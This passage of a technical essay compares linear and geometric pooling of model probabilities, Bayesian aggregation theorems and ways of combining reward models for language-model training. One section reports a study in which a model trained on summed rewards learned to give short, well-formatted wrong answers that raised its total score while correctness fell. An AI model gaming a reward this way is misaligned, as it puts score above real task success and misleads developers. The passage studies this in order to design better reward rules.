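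A rule that pools each piece separately can avoid this dependence on order only if it is a dictatorship or fails to preserve unanimity. Language models generate text in one fixed order, so a developer never sees the conflicting answers. But the example shows that pooling next-token probabilities differs from pooling whole answers.

### Agreement that two things are independent

Suppose two models agree that whether an answer is correct has nothing to do with whether it is polite. Model 1 gives each property a probability of 50%. Model 2 gives correctness 80% and politeness 60%. These are the numbers of another of Pennock and Wellman's examples, and with equal weights the pools are:

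| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Linear pool | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and polite | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.365 | 0.367 |
| Correct only | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.285 | 0.300 |
| Polite only | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.185 | 0.184 |
| Neither | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.165 | 0.150 |

The linear pool gives correctness a probability of 0.65, politeness 0.55, and both together 0.365. If the two were independent, the probability of both would be 0.358, so the linear pool makes them dependent. The geometric pool keeps them independent, because each member's distribution is a function of correctness times a function of politeness, and a product of powers of such distributions has the same form. Koliander and colleagues call this property factorization preservation. Multiplicative pools also have it if the correcting distribution factorizes.

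The discrepancy looks negligible here but can be large for rare failures. Suppose each of two filters misses 1% of harmful answers under one model and 10% under another, and the misses are independent under both models. The chance that both filters miss the same harmful answer is then about 0.5% under the linear pool and about 0.1% under the geometric pool. As with the coin of uncertain bias, the higher figure is right if exactly one of the models is correct. But a developer who multiplies the linear pool's separate miss rates, 5.5% each, will get 0.3%, which matches neither pool.

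However, geometric pools don't preserve every independence. Suppose correctness and politeness are still independent at 50% each in both models, and a third variable is whether the user approves. Both models put approval at 50%, except for correct but rude answers, where one puts it at 90% and the other at 10%. The geometric pool reduces the probability of the case where the models differ, so correct but rude answers fall from 25% to 17%, and each of the other three combinations of correctness and politeness rises to 28%. Correctness and politeness are now dependent, although they were independent in both models and the models differed only on approval.

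Linear and geometric pools both make the pooled probability of each world proportional to some function of the members' probabilities for that world. Christian Genest and Carl Wagner proved in 1987 that, with five or more worlds, the only rules of this form that preserve every independence on which the members agree are dictatorships.

The main step of the proof, as Pennock and Wellman present it, goes back to adding. Let a, b, c and d be the pooled weights, before rescaling, of "both", "first only", "second only" and "neither". Independence requires ad = bc, so d has to equal bc/a. Now split "neither" into two smaller worlds, to which the members give probabilities x and y. Changing how "neither" divides between them doesn't affect a, b or c, and the members still regard the two events as independent, so d mustn't change either. Since d is g(x) + g(y), this sum can depend only on the total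 x + y. That makes g a weighted sum, possibly plus a constant. With unanimity, only linear pools are left, and the table shows a linear pool breaking an independence. (Genest and Wagner reach dictatorship without assuming unanimity.)

Pennock and Wellman consider whether the requirement is too strong, since it covers pairs of events such as "A₃ but not A₇" and "either A₇, or A₄ without A₂", whose independence is barely informative to a modeler. They try preserving independence only between the basic variables of a model, but this is still impossible when unanimity is also required. The geometric pool does preserve a variable's independence from all the remaining variables given the values of its neighbors. These are the variables linked to it in a network whose undirected links represent direct influence.

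Genest and Wagner themselves concluded that independence preservation should not be a requirement. In *Peer Disagreement and Independence Preservation*, Wagner (2009) connects the severe limits to treating pooling like voting theory, in which one rule must handle every possible set of opinions. A developer has a particular set of models and usually knows which independence matters, perhaps because two filters run on separate data. They can then pool the models' estimates for each filter separately and multiply the results.

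### Members who differ in both beliefs and values

Harsanyi's argument for adding utilities assumes that everyone has the same beliefs. *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making* (Hylland and Zeckhauser, 1979) drops that assumption. It considers a group that forms its beliefs only from its members' beliefs and its values only from their values, then maximises expected utility. The group must adopt any belief that all members share, and must never choose an option when everyone prefers another. It can meet these conditions only by always adopting the same member's beliefs.

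Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian aggregation*, reached similar conclusions without requiring the group to form its beliefs and values separately. If the group must be indifferent whenever all its members are, and the members' beliefs or values differ enough, the result is some form of dictatorship. If the group must also prefer an option that is better for someone and worse for nobody, there is generally no way to meet both requirements. Exceptions include groups whose members all have the same beliefs or the same values.

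An example shows the reason. One model values detailed answers and another values simple ones, whoever receives them. They also make different predictions about users: the detail model gives an 80% chance that a user is a novice, and the simplicity model gives 20%. By Harsanyi's reasoning, respecting unanimity makes the group's expected utility a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities. The group then values an option that delivers one kind of answer to one kind of user, and nothing otherwise, as follows:

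| Option | If the user is a novice | If the user is an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed answer | 0.8w₁ | 0.2w₁ |
| Simple answer | 0.2w₂ | 0.8w₂ |

For an agent with one set of beliefs, every entry is the probability of that kind of user times the utility of that kind of answer, so the ratio between the columns should be the same in both rows. Here it is 4 to 1 in the first row and 1 to 4 in the second. The combined objective implies that novices are four times as common as experts when it scores detail, but only a quarter as common when it scores simplicity. The conflict disappears if one weight is zero, or if the models have the same beliefs or the same values.

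Suppose two value models assign different probabilities to the same fact, such as whether the user is a novice. Their sum respects unanimity, meaning that it prefers any option both models prefer, but it has no single probability that the user is a novice. The developer therefore has no such probability to check against data or correct.

One could let the value of an answer depend on who receives it. Mongin's *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* shows that the impossibility disappears if utilities may depend on the state of the world without restriction. The table above is then a legitimate set of utilities. But the agent's choices no longer reveal its probabilities. If a detailed answer for a novice matters more in those choices, the reason could be that novices are common or that detail is worth more to them. Mongin also examined an intermediate theory that restricts utilities enough to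 recover the probabilities, and found that versions of the impossibility return.

### Agreement for incompatible reasons

It isn't obvious that the group should respect every unanimous preference. In the example, one policy gives detailed answers to novices and simple ones to experts, and another does the reverse. The detail model predicts that the first policy will produce a detailed answer 80% of the time, while the simplicity model predicts that it will produce a simple answer 80% of the time. Both therefore score the first policy higher, by 0.8 to 0.2, although it seems to give each group the wrong kind of answer and the two predictions can't both be right. An agent that averaged the models' beliefs and averaged their values would be indifferent between the policies.

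Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls this spurious unanimity. In his example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to its fast-growing neighbor. Some want it because they expect it to end the old way of life. Others want it because they expect it to bring a little convenience and leave the old way of life intact. Mongin argues that an outside observer's reasons for building the bridge have to come from the inhabitants' reasons, and because these conflict, the inhabitants' agreement gives the observer no reason to build it.

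I find this persuasive for reward models. If a developer learns that two models score an answer highly because they make incompatible predictions, the developer has a factual question to settle rather than a consensus. But the high scores alone don't show whether the predictions behind them are compatible.

One remedy is to respect unanimity only when the members agree about both the relevant probabilities and utilities. Mongin notes that this avoids the impossibility theorem, whose proof requires at least one case of genuine agreement and one of spurious agreement. But Mongin also gives an example in which agreement about a probability is misleading. Two people each draw a ball, with replacement, from an urn in which one ball in ten is white, and each sees only their own ball. Anyone who draws a white ball will think there is a 10% chance that the number of white balls drawn is even, because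 the other ball would also have to be white. If both people report 10%, an observer who knows the setup can infer that both drew white, so the number is certainly even.

A linear pool of the two reports gives 10%, as does a geometric pool of the yes-or-no question. The geometric result changes if we pool the complete distributions over the four possible pairs of draws. The first person gives zero probability to every pair in which the first ball is black, and the second does the same for the second ball. Only "white, white" has a positive probability under both, so the geometric pool gives it 100%, while the linear pool still gives 10%. Geometric pooling recovers the two people's combined knowledge here, but only if they report more than their probability for the observer's question.

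### Adding values and multiplying beliefs

In 2004 Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler restricted the unanimity requirement to choices whose results depend only on events to which all members give the same probabilities. They proved that the group must then take arithmetic averages of its members' utilities and probabilities. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, calls this linear-linear aggregation and objects that such a group doesn't update on evidence by Bayes' rule.

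Dietrich adapts their story of two men deciding whether to fight a duel. There are three possibilities: man 1 is stronger and would win, man 2 is stronger and would win, or the two are equally strong but man 2 has a better weapon and would win. Man 1 assigns these probabilities of 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10, and man 2 assigns them 0.15, 0.15 and 0.70. Man 1's utility is 1 for winning and −5 for losing, man 2's is 1 for winning and 0 for losing, and both assign 0 to not fighting.

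Each man wants the duel, with expected utilities of 0.10 and 0.85, because each expects to win. With equal weights, the group's utility is 0.5 if man 1 wins and −2 if man 2 wins. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, so the duel is worth

0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.75

to the group, which rejects it against the men's spurious unanimity.

Then everyone learns that man 2 doesn't have a better weapon. By Bayes' rule, the group's probabilities for the remaining two possibilities should become 0.5/0.6 and 0.1/0.6, or 0.83 and 0.17. The duel is now worth about 0.08, so the group should accept it. But suppose the men update separately and the group averages again. Man 1's probabilities become 0.94 and 0.06, and man 2's become 0.5 and 0.5. The averages are 0.72 and 0.28, which makes the duel worth −0.19. Geometric pooling avoids the discrepancy:

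| How the group combines beliefs | Before learning | After learning, pool first | After learning, update first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic average | −0.75 | 0.08 | −0.19 |
| Geometric average | −0.74 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Dietrich proves that this result is general. The theorem assumes that the group maximises expected utility and has three further premises:

- When everyone learns that an event has happened, the group's new preferences are its old ones updated by Bayes' rule.
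- If all the members have the same beliefs about everything and are all indifferent between two options, so is the group.
- Small changes in the members' preferences never make the group's preferences jump.

If there are more than two states of the world, the group must combine utilities by a weighted sum and probabilities by a weighted geometric average. With only one state, there is no uncertainty about the world, and the theorem reduces to Harsanyi's.

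The second premise, which Dietrich calls minimal Pareto, is deliberately weak. It applies only when people hold the same beliefs about everything. This excludes a kind of spurious agreement that Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler's condition still allows, in which people share a belief for incompatible reasons. For example, everyone may believe that leaving the European Union would harm the British economy, some because they think government advisers said so and were right, and others because they think the advisers denied it and were wrong.

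Under minimal Pareto, the weights on members' values can be zero or even negative unless the group is also required to favor whatever is better for someone and worse for nobody, given shared beliefs. The weights may change if the members' values change, but not if only their beliefs do.

The premises permit arithmetic averaging of beliefs when there are exactly two states, because learning that an event has happened then either leaves the members' beliefs unchanged or makes them certain of the state. This is little help to a developer with two safety critics that each output one probability of harm, because most evidence about harm is uncertain. In the earlier example with critics at 2% and 50%, the order of updating and averaging affected the result even though there were only two outcomes.

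A group that violates Bayes' rule can accept bets that together lose money whatever happens. Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak (2014), in *Groupthink*, extend the usual betting argument for updating by Bayes' rule from individuals to groups. In the duel, the group that averages arithmetically would pay 83 cents for a ticket that returns $1 if man 1 is stronger, with a refund if man 2 has a better weapon. If the group learns that man 2 has no better weapon, it updates the members separately and sells the ticket back for 72 cents, losing 11 cents. If he has one, the group gets its refund. A bookmaker can make the group lose in both cases by also selling it a ticket that pays 11 cents if man 2 has no better weapon. The group gives this a 60% probability, so it would pay about 7 cents for the ticket, and it loses that amount in either case.

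Like Genest's theorem, this one covers only rules that make the group's preferences depend on nothing but the members' current preferences. Dietrich shows that arithmetic averaging still fails if the weights vary with those preferences. It works if the weights depend on a record of past predictions. Man 1 had given the learned fact a probability of 0.9 and man 2 had given it 0.3, so Raiffa's rule changes their belief weights to 75% and 25% and leaves the weights on their values equal. The group's probability that man 1 is stronger is then 0.83, as Bayes' rule requires.

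### Whether a reward is a belief or a value

Under Dietrich's theorem, a developer should add values and multiply beliefs, so the developer has to know which of the two a model's score represents. A safety critic's probability of harm is the clearest case of a belief, and a developer's decision about how bad a given harm would be is the clearest case of a value. An ordinary reward model usually mixes the two. Judges may prefer one medical answer to another because they think it is more likely to be right or because they think its mistakes are less serious, and the reward model learns a single score from their choices.

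The mixture affects decisions. Suppose two models score an answer about the dose of a drug. Model 1 assigns the answer a 90% chance of being correct, a value of 1 if it is correct and −1 if it is wrong. Model 2 assigns it a 50% chance of being correct, a value of 1 if it is correct and −9 if it is wrong. The expected scores are 0.8 and −4, which average −1.6. If both models assign a refusal −1, a developer who averages the scores will choose the refusal.

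The values and beliefs can also be combined separately. The average values are 1 for a correct answer and −5 for a wrong one. The geometric pool of the probabilities is 75%, so answering is worth 0.75 − 0.25 × 5 = −0.5, which is better than refusing. Averaging the probabilities arithmetically gives 70% and a value of −0.8, which leads to the same decision. The scores gave a different result because they applied the more pessimistic probability only to the more severe penalty.

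When the facts matter, a developer should train models that predict outcomes separately from models that judge how good those outcomes are. This isn't always possible, and a finished reward can't be split back into the two parts, because an 80% chance of a benefit worth 1 and a 40% chance of a benefit worth 2 both score 0.8.

The geometric average in the theorem applies to probabilities that describe the world. Adding rewards also multiplies probabilities, but these are the policies' probabilities of giving each answer, so adding two rewards does not reconcile the beliefs inside them.

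### When only rankings are available

Some developers may want to avoid the problem of units by using only each model's ranking of the answers. A theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951 limits this approach. It applies to rules that turn every possible combination of the models' rankings of at least three answers into one overall ranking. If every model ranks A above B, the overall ranking must do so too, and the overall ranking of A and B must depend only on how the models rank those two. Arrow proved that only a dictatorship meets these conditions.

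The core of a standard proof uses decisive sets, which are sets of members that the group always follows when they agree. The set of all members is decisive, by unanimity. Suppose a decisive set is split into two parts, where the first part ranks A over B over C, the second ranks C over A over B, and everyone else ranks B over C over A. The whole decisive set ranks A above B, so the group does too. If the group also ranks A above C, it matches the first part's ranking against everyone else's. If it doesn't, it must rank C above B, which matches the second part's ranking against everyone else's. It can be shown that a part that prevails on one pair in this way is decisive on every pair. So every decisive set with more than one member contains a smaller one, and repeated splitting leaves a single decisive member, who is a dictator.

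Linear pools avoid dictatorship because a group can choose a number between its members' numbers, whereas no ranking lies halfway between "A above B" and "B above A". Scores avoid Arrow's conclusion only if their sizes are comparable across models. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that the conclusion still holds if each member's utility scale has its own arbitrary zero and unit.

Fitting a single Bradley–Terry model to the choices of judges who disagree violates Arrow's condition about pairs, because the order of two answers can depend on which other answers are in the data. Suppose that three judges rank A over B over C, two rank B over C over A, and the developer collects every comparison equally often. If the data included only A and B, the model would give A the higher reward, since 60% of judges prefer it. With C included, the model gives B the higher reward and predicts that 58% of judges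 will prefer B to A, because B always beats C while A beats C only 60% of the time.

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) identifies a more serious failure. When rewards are weighted sums of an answer's features, Bradley–Terry fitting and a broad family of similar methods can rank answer B above answer A even when every judge prefers A. This can happen because one set of weights has to fit all the comparisons at once, and a better fit on other comparisons can outweigh the unanimous judgment. The paper also constructs a rule that always respects unanimous judgments.

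## What happens when the models disagree

If all the models rank the same answer highest, so do the linear and geometric pools. When the models' top answers differ, the linear pool keeps all of them, while the geometric pool shifts toward answers to which no model gives a very low probability. Neither rule guarantees that an answer does well on every objective. A developer who wants that has to combine the models' estimates of whether an answer is good enough, rather than their rewards or policies.

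### Keeping favorites or avoiding rejections

As mentioned earlier, the linear pool is the q that minimises the weighted average of KL(pᵢ ‖ q), and the geometric pool minimises the weighted average of KL(q ‖ pᵢ). Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, prove both results in a few lines. For the geometric pool, call the pool g, and let Z be the sum of the products p₁^w₁ × … × pₙ^wₙ before rescaling. The weighted average of the members' log-probabilities is log g + log Z, so

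w₁KL(q ‖ p₁) + … + wₙKL(q ‖ pₙ) = KL(q ‖ g) − log Z.

Only the first term on the right depends on q, and it reaches its minimum of zero when q = g. If we swap the arguments of the KL divergence, the weighted average equals KL(m ‖ q) plus terms that don't depend on q, where m is the linear pool, so the best q is m.

In the cleaning-products example, the helpfulness policy gives the full answer, the careful answer and the refusal probabilities of 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01, and the safety policy gives them 0.01, 0.39 and 0.60. With equal weights, the average divergences are:

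| Order of the divergence | Linear pool | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|
| KL(pᵢ ‖ q), from member to pool | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| KL(q ‖ pᵢ), from pool to member | 0.93 | 0.70 |

KL(pᵢ ‖ q) is an average over the answers a member gives, so it is large when the pool rarely gives an answer the member gives often. To keep it small, the linear pool has to leave substantial probability on both the full answer (0.355) and the refusal (0.305). KL(q ‖ pᵢ) is an average over the answers the pool gives, so it is large when the pool often gives an answer a member almost never gives. The full answer and the refusal each have probability 0.01 under one of the policies, so the geometric pool moves probability away from both, and the careful answer gets the highest probability, 0.68.

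Koliander and colleagues list another pair of measures that lead to the same two pools. The linear pool minimises squared differences between probabilities, and the geometric pool minimises squared differences between their logarithms. One member's strong rejection affects the geometric pool so much because 0.01 is very far from 0.70 on a log scale.

Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation*, compare the linear pool to a logical OR and the geometric pool to a logical AND. Both are power means of the members' probabilities, rescaled to sum to one, with an exponent of 1 for the linear pool and 0 for the geometric pool. The paper proves that for any exponent from 0 to 1, the pool gives every outcome at least the geometric average of the members' probabilities for it. Its logarithmic score is therefore never worse than the members'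 average, whichever outcome occurs.

The proof has two steps. A power mean with an exponent of 0 or more is at least as large as the geometric average. If the exponent is also no more than 1, the power mean is no larger than the arithmetic average, so the values sum to at most one before rescaling, and rescaling can only increase them. Outside this range, the guarantee fails for some distributions. The minimum and the maximum both fail in the running example:

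| Rule | Full | Careful | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric average, not rescaled | 0.084 | 0.336 | 0.077 |
| Minimum, rescaled | 0.03 | 0.94 | 0.03 |
| Geometric pool | 0.17 | 0.68 | 0.16 |
| Linear pool | 0.355 | 0.340 | 0.305 |
| Maximum, rescaled | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.36 |

The minimum falls short on the two answers where the policies disagree, and the maximum falls short on the one where they roughly agree. This is a reason to avoid both rules when the models are forecasters. The guarantee is modest, however, because it is relative to the average member, and the best member may still beat the pool.

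### A high total can hide a low score

The geometric pool resembles an AND, but averaging rewards produces the same pool, so a high enough score on one objective can make up for a low score on another. In the running example, the safety policy is 39 times as likely to give the careful answer as the full one, while the helpfulness policy is only 2.4 times as likely to give the full answer as the careful one. If the helpfulness policy's ratio were above 39, the geometric pool would favor the full answer.

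*Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of compensation in training. The researchers trained a model on mathematics problems with equally weighted rewards for a correct answer, the right format and a suitable length. Between steps 35 and 40, the average total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 out of 3, while the average reward for correctness fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The model had learned to give short, well-formatted wrong answers. None of the three rewards was faulty, but a point for format counted as much toward the total as a point for correctness.

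The final results show the same trade-off. Training Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model, with fixed equal weights lowered its average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks from 55.9% to 37.5%, while its format score rose from 25.6 to 94.4. A method that kept shifting weight toward lagging rewards reached an accuracy of 60.7%. But the fixed-weight model did better on the developer's stated measure, the plain average of three scores that included accuracy and format, with 75.4 against 66.8 for the adaptive method.

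Summing the rewards was only part of the problem, since correct answers in the right format and length would have earned the full 3 points. Training led to an easier solution instead. But that solution would have earned less under a rule that gave little credit for format when the answer was wrong.

### The log-sigmoid rule

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive such a rule from a statement of what training should achieve. They want the trained policy to give the answers that the reference policy would give if one kept only its good ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an answer y, given that it is good, is proportional to

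π₀(y) × P(good | y).

Raising the second factor to the power 1/β lets the developer control how strongly training favors good answers. Ordinary training on a reward u leads to π₀(y) × exp(u(y)/β), rescaled. The two match if

u(y) = log P(good | y).

The next step is to define "good". Wang and colleagues call an answer good if a judge would prefer it to a chosen reference answer for the same prompt. If the reference answer has reward r_ref, the Bradley–Terry model gives the chance of this as σ(r(y) − r_ref), so the new reward is

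u(y) = log σ(r(y) − r_ref).

The transformed reward uses only the difference between an answer's raw reward and the reference's, so the arbitrary constant in a Bradley–Terry reward cancels. It rises almost one for one with the raw reward far below the reference and is nearly flat far above it. Suppose two answers beat the reference with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999. With β = 1, training on the raw reward multiplies the odds of the second answer over the first by about 10, although people might barely notice the difference between them. Training on the transformed reward multiplies those odds by 1.01.

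With several objectives, the developer wants answers that are good on all of them. If the judgments are independent given the prompt and the answer, the chance that an answer is good on everything is the product of the separate chances. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

u(y) = log σ(r₁(y) − r₁,ref) + … + log σ(rₙ(y) − rₙ,ref).

So the developer adds the log-probabilities that an answer is good, instead of adding raw rewards. Wang and colleagues illustrate the difference with two answers and two objectives. One answer has a 0.90 chance of being good on each objective. The other has a 0.45 chance on the first and a 0.99 chance on the second.

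| Answer | Chance on objective 1 | Chance on objective 2 | Product of the odds | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.90 | 0.90 | 9 × 9 = 81 | 0.81 |
| Lopsided | 0.45 | 0.99 | 0.82 × 99 = 81 | 0.45 |

An answer's raw reward minus the reference's is the logarithm of its odds of being preferred to the reference. Adding raw rewards therefore multiplies these odds, and the two answers tie. Under the new rule, training multiplies the odds of the balanced answer over the lopsided one by 0.81/0.4455, or about 1.8, when β is 1, and by nearly 400 when β is 0.1.

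The odds of being good on one objective can grow without limit, but a probability can't exceed 1, so the chance of being good on both objectives is never higher than the lower of the two chances. An answer with a 0.45 chance of being good on safety therefore can't beat the balanced answer, however helpful it is. Unlike with the minimum, though, a higher chance on one objective can still partly make up for a lower chance on the other. The lopsided answer would beat one with a 0.60 chance on each objective, since 0.60 × 0.60 is 0.36.

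The protection also weakens when all the available answers are poor, because the rule is then nearly a raw sum again. An answer that falls 4 below the references on both objectives has an advantage of only about 1.1 to 1 over one that falls 6 below on the first and 2 below on the second. The developer therefore has to choose references that the model can reach. Wang and colleagues use the references in place of weights. Lowering the reference for one objective makes its reward level off sooner, so training concentrates on the others.

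### Tests of the rule

Wang and colleagues tested the rule on Anthropic's public datasets of human comparisons, with about 44,000 for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. They trained a small reward model on half of each dataset, then used the helpfulness prompts from the other half to train PaLM-2-XXS, a small Google model, with several different KL penalties. For the baseline, a weighted sum of raw rewards, they tried weights from 0.1 to 0.9 and reported the best, which was 0.6 for helpfulness. They also tested generating up to 191 answers and keeping the one with the highest combined reward.

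An answer counted as a win if a larger evaluator model scored it above the starting model's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness. The log-sigmoid rule won more often than the baseline at every level of divergence from the starting model. Wang and colleagues attribute its advantage at low divergence, where there was little reward hacking, mainly to the AND effect. At high divergence the baseline deteriorated, and the gap became much larger. The log-sigmoid rule's answers also scored more evenly on the two objectives.

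The test favors the new rule in one respect, because a win required both helpfulness and harmlessness, the combination the rule was designed to produce. A developer willing to trade some harmlessness for helpfulness would have used another measure. The evaluator also learned from the same comparison data as the reward models, so it may have shared some of their errors. In a separate test on helpfulness alone, neither half of the transformation helped on its own. Subtracting a reference reward for each prompt changed nothing, and applying the log-sigmoid without that subtraction did worse than the raw reward.

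In *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025), Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues tested a related idea on the same datasets with Gemma 2B, another small Google model. They left the helpfulness reward unchanged, but doubled the harmlessness reward below a threshold and took a logarithm above it. Excluding ties, a larger model rated the resulting answers higher than those from training on an unweighted sum in 75% of comparisons for harmlessness and 52% for helpfulness. Ties made up 55% of the harmlessness comparisons.

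They then removed one part of the transformation at a time:

| Harmlessness reward | Preferred for harmlessness | Preferred for helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Doubled below, logarithm above | 75% | 52% |
| Logarithm above only | 88% | 7% |
| Doubled below only | 65% | 60% |

Doubling the penalty for low scores did about as well on average as the full transformation. The logarithm alone made the model evasive, and 82% of the harmlessness comparisons were ties. The extra weight on low scores therefore seems to have mattered more than the levelling off at high scores. Maura-Rivero and colleagues compared the method only with an unweighted sum, so the experiment can't show whether better weights would have done as well.

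A later comparison was less favorable to the log-sigmoid itself. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma2-2B on a single reward and compared its answers with the starting model's on AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusting for length. The model trained on the raw reward won 0.1% of the comparisons, the one trained with the log-sigmoid won 47.6%, and the one trained on σ(r − r_ref), without the logarithm, won 70.8%. So the log-sigmoid prevented a collapse but left the model slightly worse than before training. Fu and colleagues argue that a reward should have limits, and the log-sigmoid has no lower limit.

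Their experiment didn't combine rewards. Adding several values of σ(r − r_ref) would give the expected number of objectives on which the answer is good, which isn't a conjunction. An answer with chances of 0.50 and 1.00 would beat one with 0.74 and 0.74, although the second is more likely to be good on both. Multiplying the chances would preserve the conjunction and keep the reward between 0 and 1.

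### Multiplying the scores themselves

OpenAI's safe-completion training for GPT-5 uses a product of this kind. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* gives the reward as h × s, where h scores helpfulness, s scores safety, and both run from 0 to 1. If we treat the scores as independent probabilities that a response is good on each measure, h × s is the probability that it is good on both. The reward is the product itself, whereas Wang and colleagues use its logarithm.

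Taking the logarithm of the product penalizes the worst answers much more heavily. For a perfectly helpful answer, raising safety from 0.01 to 0.02 adds only 0.01 to the product, but adds as much to its logarithm as raising safety from 0.5 to 1. The logarithm also rules out any answer with a score of zero. With the plain product, the best possible answer's probability increases relative to the worst's by at most a factor of e^(1/β), which is about 2.7 when β is 1 and 22,000 when β is 0.1.

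Multiplying the scores could also give every refusal no reward, since refusing doesn't do what the user asked. OpenAI avoids this by counting indirect helpfulness in h, such as explaining a refusal and suggesting safe alternatives. In a comparison between models with otherwise matched training, the safe-completion model was safer on requests with both harmless and harmful uses, and about as safe on the rest. The two models differed in their whole approach to safety training, including the example answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of multiplying.

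Other developers soften the product so that one low score doesn't cancel out the others. *SCOPE-RL* (2026), which trains models to reason more efficiently, multiplies its reward by a factor 1 − λf for each kind of flawed step, where f is the share of steps with that flaw and λ is less than 1. With λ = 0.5, an answer made up only of redundant steps would still keep half its reward. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), a system for ranking lists of items, takes a weighted geometric mean of its scores after raising the lowest ones to a small positive floor. According to the paper, this does not guarantee an improvement on every objective.

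The choice between adding and multiplying rewards sometimes makes little difference. *Self-Harmony* (2025) compared a product of several reward components with a weighted sum when training a model on mathematics. The weights matched each component's influence in the product. The final results were similar, though the model improved slightly faster early on with the product. This would be expected if the components seldom conflicted, because a sum and a product can rank answers differently only when each answer is better on a different component.

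### Judgments that are not independent

The log-sigmoid rule multiplies the chances that an answer is good on each objective, which assumes that the judgments are independent once the prompt and answer are fixed. Wang and colleagues point out that separate reward models can't give the chance that an answer is good on every objective without an assumption of this kind. If the chances for two objectives are a and b, the chance of both can be anything from a + b − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) to the smaller of a and b.

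This problem doesn't affect the paper's own example, because the balanced answer wins whatever the correlation. Its chance of being good on both objectives is between 0.80 and 0.90, while the lopsided answer's is between 0.44 and 0.45. The ranking can change in closer cases. An answer with chances of 0.70 and 0.70 has a product of 0.49, and one with 0.55 and 0.95 has a product of 0.52, so the rule ranks the second higher. But if judges' approvals on the two objectives overlap as much as possible, the answers' true chances of being good on both are 0.70 and 0.55, and the first is better.

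When the models are positively correlated, the product of their probabilities is too low, and the error grows with the number of models. If ten models each give an answer a 0.90 chance, the product is 0.35, but the right figure is 0.90 if all ten measure the same thing.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured the correlation between the errors of ten AI judges. On RewardBench v2, a collection of test comparisons, the average correlation between two judges was 0.206, which made ten agreeing judges equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. When one judge was wrong, another was also wrong 50% of the time, 1.36 times its usual error rate. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, the average correlation was 0.273, and ten agreeing judges were equivalent to 2.9 independent ones.

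Some of this correlation arises because certain comparisons are hard for every judge. After an adjustment for difficulty, the correlation fell to 0.111 on both datasets. The adjusted figure is closer to the one that matters for the log-sigmoid rule, which assumes independence only for a given prompt and answer. By the same formula, ten judges with a correlation of 0.111 are about as informative as five independent ones. These judges all answered the same question, so the result applies most directly to several models of one objective. Judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness may be more or less correlated. A developer can avoid assuming independence by asking judges whether an answer is good in every respect and training one model on their replies.

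### Whether every member can gain

Lee and colleagues ask when pooling can leave every member better off. They treat each member as an agent whose welfare from an outcome y is log pᵢ(y), the log-probability that the member itself gives to y. A member gains if the average of log pᵢ is higher when outcomes come from the pool P than when they come from the member's own distribution. The gain is

H(pᵢ) − H(P) − KL(P ‖ pᵢ),

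where H is the entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is.

With a linear pool, at least one member has a negative gain unless all the members are identical. A mixture of different distributions has a higher entropy than its members have on average, so the weighted average of the first two terms is negative. The divergences can only lower it further. The weighted average of the gains is therefore negative, so at least one gain must be negative too.

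With two outcomes, a geometric pool can't help one member without hurting another either. If member i gives the first outcome probability xᵢ and the pool gives it x, the member's gain is

(x − xᵢ) × log(xᵢ / (1 − xᵢ)).

When two members assign different probabilities, the pooled x lies between them. If both members favor the same outcome, the more confident one loses and the less confident one gains. If they favor different outcomes, both lose.

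With three or more outcomes, everyone can gain from a geometric pool. Lee and colleagues construct members that share a favorite outcome and each give a small probability to a different alternative. A simple case with equal weights is:

| Distribution | Shared favorite | Alternative 1 | Alternative 2 | Member 1's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.01 | −0.38 |
| Member 2 | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.10 | −0.59 |
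| Geometric pool | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.03 | −0.34 |
| Linear pool | 0.89 | 0.055 | 0.055 | −0.48 |

By symmetry, member 2 also gains from the geometric pool and loses from the linear one. The theorem shows only that such cases exist. Lee and colleagues also prove that for some groups, no choice of weights lets every member gain. In the cleaning-products example with equal weights, both policies lose from either pool, but they lose less from the geometric one. The careful answer wins there as a compromise that gives neither policy more of what it favors.

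These results depend on treating log-probability as welfare. Lee and colleagues justify this by noting that language models learn to give high log-probability to their training text. But that training rewards a model for predicting text that people wrote. It doesn't follow that the model is better off when outcomes to which it assigns high probability occur.

Under this measure, member 1 would do best if the shared favorite happened every time. Its welfare would then be −0.12, well above the −0.34 it gets from the pool. The gain from pooling therefore comes from concentrating on an outcome that both members already preferred, and either member could do that alone by always choosing it.

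Lee and colleagues themselves show that the results change if welfare is separate from probability. Suppose two members are each nearly certain of a different outcome, but each would prefer the outcome the other expects. An equal-weight pool, whether geometric or linear, gives each outcome 50%, and both members gain. This situation is quite possible for two forecasters, but it would be strange for two policies trained to pursue what they value.

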